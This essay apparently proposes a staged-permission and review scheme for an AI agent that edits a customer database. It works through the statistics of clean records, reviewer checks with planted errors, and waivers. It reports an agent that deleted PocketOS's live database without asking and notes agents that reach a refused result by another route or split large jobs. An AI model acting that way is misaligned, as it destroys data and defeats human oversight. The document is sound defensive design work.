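After 300 supervised tasks, the agent may act without prior approval inside narrow limits, and a reviewer examines each result within a day. The limits widen at 3,000 tasks. This corresponds to the weather rule, and all its numbers are hypothetical.

| Condition | New agent, 300 to 2,999 tasks | Established agent, 3,000 tasks or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The company can restore the old values within 1 hour | Within 24 hours |
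| Records affected | 20 per task and 200 a day | 500 per task and 5,000 a day |
| Access rights | Only the table that the task concerns | The whole customer database |
| Ambiguity of the instruction | It lists each record and the change to make | It gives a rule and the expected number of records |
| Permanent deletion | Two employees approve | Two employees approve |

Separate software checks the conditions before each group of changes. If any condition fails, the agent stops and asks the reviewer, even halfway through a task.

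Suppose an employee writes, "Merge the duplicate accounts in Ohio. There should be about 40." The agent finds 38. A new agent needs approval because the task involves more than 20 records and the instruction doesn't list them. An established agent can proceed because 38 is within 10 percent of the expected 40. If it had found 4,000, the software would have stopped it before the first change.

The daily limit prevents an agent from splitting one large job into many small ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses the same problem with an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

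*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also separates work by stakes. It proposes giving agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that vary with risk for high-stakes tasks.

### Who may review a new agent

A proven reviewer has examined 200 tasks on this database and, in the past month, has caught at least 18 of 20 errors that a colleague planted among the agent's proposals. Someone who notices only half of the planted errors would pass this check about once in 5,000 tries. A less experienced reviewer can work with an established agent, much as a new first officer can fly with a captain who knows the aircraft.

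The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported a similar rule at Amazon, based on an internal email obtained by the Financial Times. Under the reported rule, which followed several outages, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes they made with AI. But Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that it did not require the sign-off, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved code AI had written. Somebody at a large company probably considered such a rule, but the case doesn't show whether it works.

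### What a clean record proves

The 300 and 3,000 tasks come from a statistical shortcut, the rule of three. If an agent has a probability *p* of a serious failure on each task, its chance of completing *n* independent tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Tasks without a serious failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
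|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on computer networks, uses the same calculation to plan its tests. A claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1 percent of runs requires a few hundred runs with no damage.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. But an agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day and fails seriously on 0.1 percent of them has one serious failure a day on average. The company can accept that if it can restore the affected records, but not if the agent has permanently deleted them. So two employees approve permanent deletions even when the agent has gone a long time without a serious failure.

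The calculation also assumes that each task is independent evidence. Suppose the 3,000 tasks came from 300 faulty data imports, ten from each, and the agent always handles all ten the same way. The company then has only 300 independent observations, and the bound is 1 percent. Medical researchers have the same problem when they treat a patient repeatedly. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* found no harm in three trials with young children, and calculated separate bounds for no, partial and complete correlation between treatments of the same child.

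A record of no failures also counts as evidence only if somebody could have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a report that they found none. If the database reviewer catches only half of the agent's failures, the upper bound on its failure rate doubles.

#### Why easy tasks say little about hard ones

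Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 tasks were address corrections and 30 were merges of accounts with conflicting payment histories. The bound is 0.1 percent for all the tasks together, but about 10 percent for the merges alone. If the company then assigns the agent mostly merges, the 0.1 percent bound no longer applies.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes the same point about driverless cars, since summer driving is a poor sample of winter conditions. Its method calculates how much further work a clean record supports, given people's initial confidence that the system had no dangerous faults. If that confidence was 50 percent, 3,000 clean tasks would support 95 percent confidence in only the next 600. If it was 92 percent, they would support the same confidence in the next 15,000.

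Confidence as high as 92 percent is more plausible for a simple program that blocks large deletions than for the agent. Bishop and colleagues doubt that complex systems based on machine learning can normally justify that much confidence. The database scheme therefore still requires checks on one in 20 tasks, chosen at random, after the agent becomes established.

Another limitation of testing steps separately is that the results justify far fewer attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, in which an agent has failed all ten attempts at each step. It calculates how many more attempts at individual steps the agent could make while the company remains 97.5 percent confident that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 percent. The answer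 is at least 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

A database agent that finds a password in one task keeps its progress if it can still use that password in the next. The company should therefore end the agent's access and erase any saved passwords after each task. Even then, the calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this assumption.

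### Which experience counts

A task counts toward the 3,000 only if the same system performed it on live records and a proven reviewer examined the result. Work on the test copy counts only toward qualification. Copies of the system can pool their tasks if they do the same kind of work on the same database.

A harmful change that the supervisor blocks still counts as a failure. Otherwise, a good supervisor would make a bad agent look safe. After any serious failure, the count for that kind of task returns to zero, and the company must explain and correct the fault before starting again. Without the requirement to explain and correct the fault, the company could keep making small changes until an unsafe agent passed by chance. If ten versions each had a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure would be about 40 percent.

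Experience from another database might deserve partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a driverless car has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 such scenarios from the old setting raised confidence from 84.4 percent to about 89.9 percent, but evidence from the new setting raised it more. The database scheme gives no credit for experience from other databases because the benefit is modest and people would argue about how similar two databases are.

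#### After disuse or a change

After 90 days, the agent repeats 300 supervised tasks. Its skills won't have faded, but the database may have new fields or the company may have new rules. If the company changes the model, the tools or the access rights, the agent must take a new test on the copy and then repeat the 300 supervised tasks.

If it changes only the wording of the instructions, it can replay 300 past tasks on the test copy, including every one that went wrong. Replaying tasks is better than comparing the old and new versions on paper, which was not enough for the 737 MAX.

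*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* has a comparable rule. An agent's authority shrinks when the evidence for it lapses or no longer applies. It can grow back when someone restores the evidence, up to a ceiling set by the person or organization the agent works for.

### Who may waive a threshold

Any reviewer may tighten a limit at any time. To loosen one, the company needs approval from the employee responsible for the database and a second person whose work does not depend on the task. They record the reason for the waiver, which covers one task and expires after 24 hours. The waiver gives the company some flexibility but, unlike the discretion that check pilots lost in 1961, does not end the restriction early.

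Nobody may waive the requirement for a working backup or the second approval for permanent deletions. A task done under a waiver doesn't count toward the 3,000, so a manager cannot use waivers to speed up an agent's promotion.

The agent cannot waive its own limits, even in an emergency. Captains have that power, but a company, unlike a crew in flight, can usually stop the work or find someone else to decide. The agent also may not give permissions to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests separate limits on who can grant which permissions, because an agent that can do a task may not be able to judge whether another agent is trustworthy.

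### Three difficult cases

#### An urgent repair

Suppose a faulty import puts the wrong email addresses on 4,000 accounts at two in the morning, and the billing program will send invoices at six. The company's AI agent is new and is limited to 20 records per task.

The employee on call pauses the invoices, which removes most of the danger and much of the urgency. The agent prepares the repair on a test copy, and the employee checks a sample against yesterday's backup. The employee then wakes a second approver, and the two of them waive the record limit for this task. At one change a second, the repair takes about 67 minutes.

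Without a waiver, the employee could split the repair into 200 groups of 20 and approve each one. That would technically stay within the limit, but nobody reads 200 nearly identical requests carefully at night, so one considered waiver is safer. If the second approver doesn't answer, the invoices go out late. That delay is acceptable here, but an organization that could not pause the harm, such as a hospital, would need two people on duty.

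#### A routine task that turns dangerous

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database to an AI agent doing a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. According to a report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent found that its login details did not match and deleted a storage volume without stopping to ask. The company then had a 30-hour crisis.

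In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder puts more blame on the surrounding systems. The agent could use an access token that worked outside the test environment. Railway, the cloud provider, allowed a single command to delete the volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

A check at the start would have approved this job, because fixing a problem in a test environment sounds harmless. Under the database scheme, the token would not have reached the live system, and the deletion would have needed two approvals. The qualification test includes a login problem, so it might also have exposed the agent's habit of improvising. The test is the weakest of these protections, since an agent may pass it and then behave differently in real work.

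Refusing one command may also leave the agent free to reach the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises this problem. In the database scheme, a refusal therefore stops the whole task until a person restarts it.

Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Such a delay lets the company undo a deletion even if every other check fails, provided somebody notices the loss within two days.

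#### A supervisor who approves everything

A supervisor who approves every request without checking gives even an unreliable agent a perfect record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and warns that manual review can become habitual.

The software website Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands. The gap is large, though the company was testing its own product.

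If the database supervisor caught 13.6 percent of failures, 3,000 approved tasks would provide as much evidence as about 400 perfectly checked tasks. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.7 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

The planted errors should expose this supervisor within a month. The supervisor then loses proven status, and the agent loses credit for every task since the last check the supervisor passed. Weber and Taneja also recommend planting errors, because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people. It reports that outside testers have measured this for AI monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

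Better approval prompts would help too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. The database supervisor would instead see how many records will change, examples of the old and new values, and how long it would take to restore the data. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests showing recoverability in the prompt. The supervisor would also hand over to a colleague after 50 tasks.

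A careless supervisor can still go undetected for up to a month under this scheme. During that time, the limits on access and the ability to restore records have to contain the damage.

### What the scheme costs

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each task, 3,000 tasks take 100 hours. Reviewing that many tasks for each of an agent's four kinds of work takes 400 hours. A company that changes the model every three months would need 1,600 hours a year, most of one employee's working time. Lowering the bound to 0.01 percent would take ten times as many hours.

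Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. The company will therefore reject or delay many agents that it could have used safely.

The company also loses some speed. Anthropic reports that users of its automatic mode on business plans complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. People who choose that mode may already work faster, so the figure does not measure how much approval slows work. Isolated environments also need upkeep because engineers must configure each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

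The cost of requalifying also gives a company a reason to keep an old model, even when a newer one is safer. Replaying past tasks reduces this cost, but a new model must still complete the 300 supervised tasks. For a small company whose agent only corrects addresses, the full scheme probably isn't worth the money. Reliable backups and an agent that can't delete anything would provide much of the same protection.

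### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

The 3,000-task threshold follows from a choice about acceptable risk, though nothing changes in an agent between its 2,999th task and its 3,000th. A company that tolerates a failure rate of 0.1 percent needs 3,000 clean tasks, and one that tolerates 0.2 percent needs 1,500. Arguing about the tolerance is more useful than arguing about the number of tasks.

The company can set the limits on records according to how many it could repair if the agent made mistakes. If an employee needs six minutes to fix a record by hand, fixing 20 takes two hours, which the company can manage in a day. Fixing 500 would take 50 hours, so the higher limit makes sense only if the company has tested an automatic way to restore them.

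*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) goes further and derives a threshold from data. Experts check a sample of an AI system's answers from a pilot period. The method then selects the rule that releases the most answers without review while keeping errors among them below a stated limit, with a stated level of confidence. The database company could use this method to choose the limit of 20 records, but it would still have to decide how many errors to accept.

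A combined score usually hides choices similar to those behind separate limits, so it can look less arbitrary. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a score as 0.5 times an agent's trust plus 0.3 times its stability, minus 0.2 times the risk. With each measured from 0 to 1, an agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.6 at the highest possible risk, while one with trust of 0.6 and stability of 0.7 scores 0.51 at no risk. A good record can therefore outweigh any danger, which the separate limit on permanent deletion prevents.

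A more serious objection is that the early tasks put real customers at risk to produce the evidence. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of a talk about autonomous vehicles, argues that relying on accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. It suggests extending permission based on the safety case instead.

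*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) defends a stepwise approach for aircraft. At first, regulators need only enough confidence to cover the early months of a small fleet, and each safe period supports a larger fleet. But that argument starts with extensive assurance before the first passenger flight. The database company likewise needs good reasons to expect its first live task to be safe, such as backups it has restored and access rights it has tried to break, because a record of clean tasks can only justify widening the limits later.
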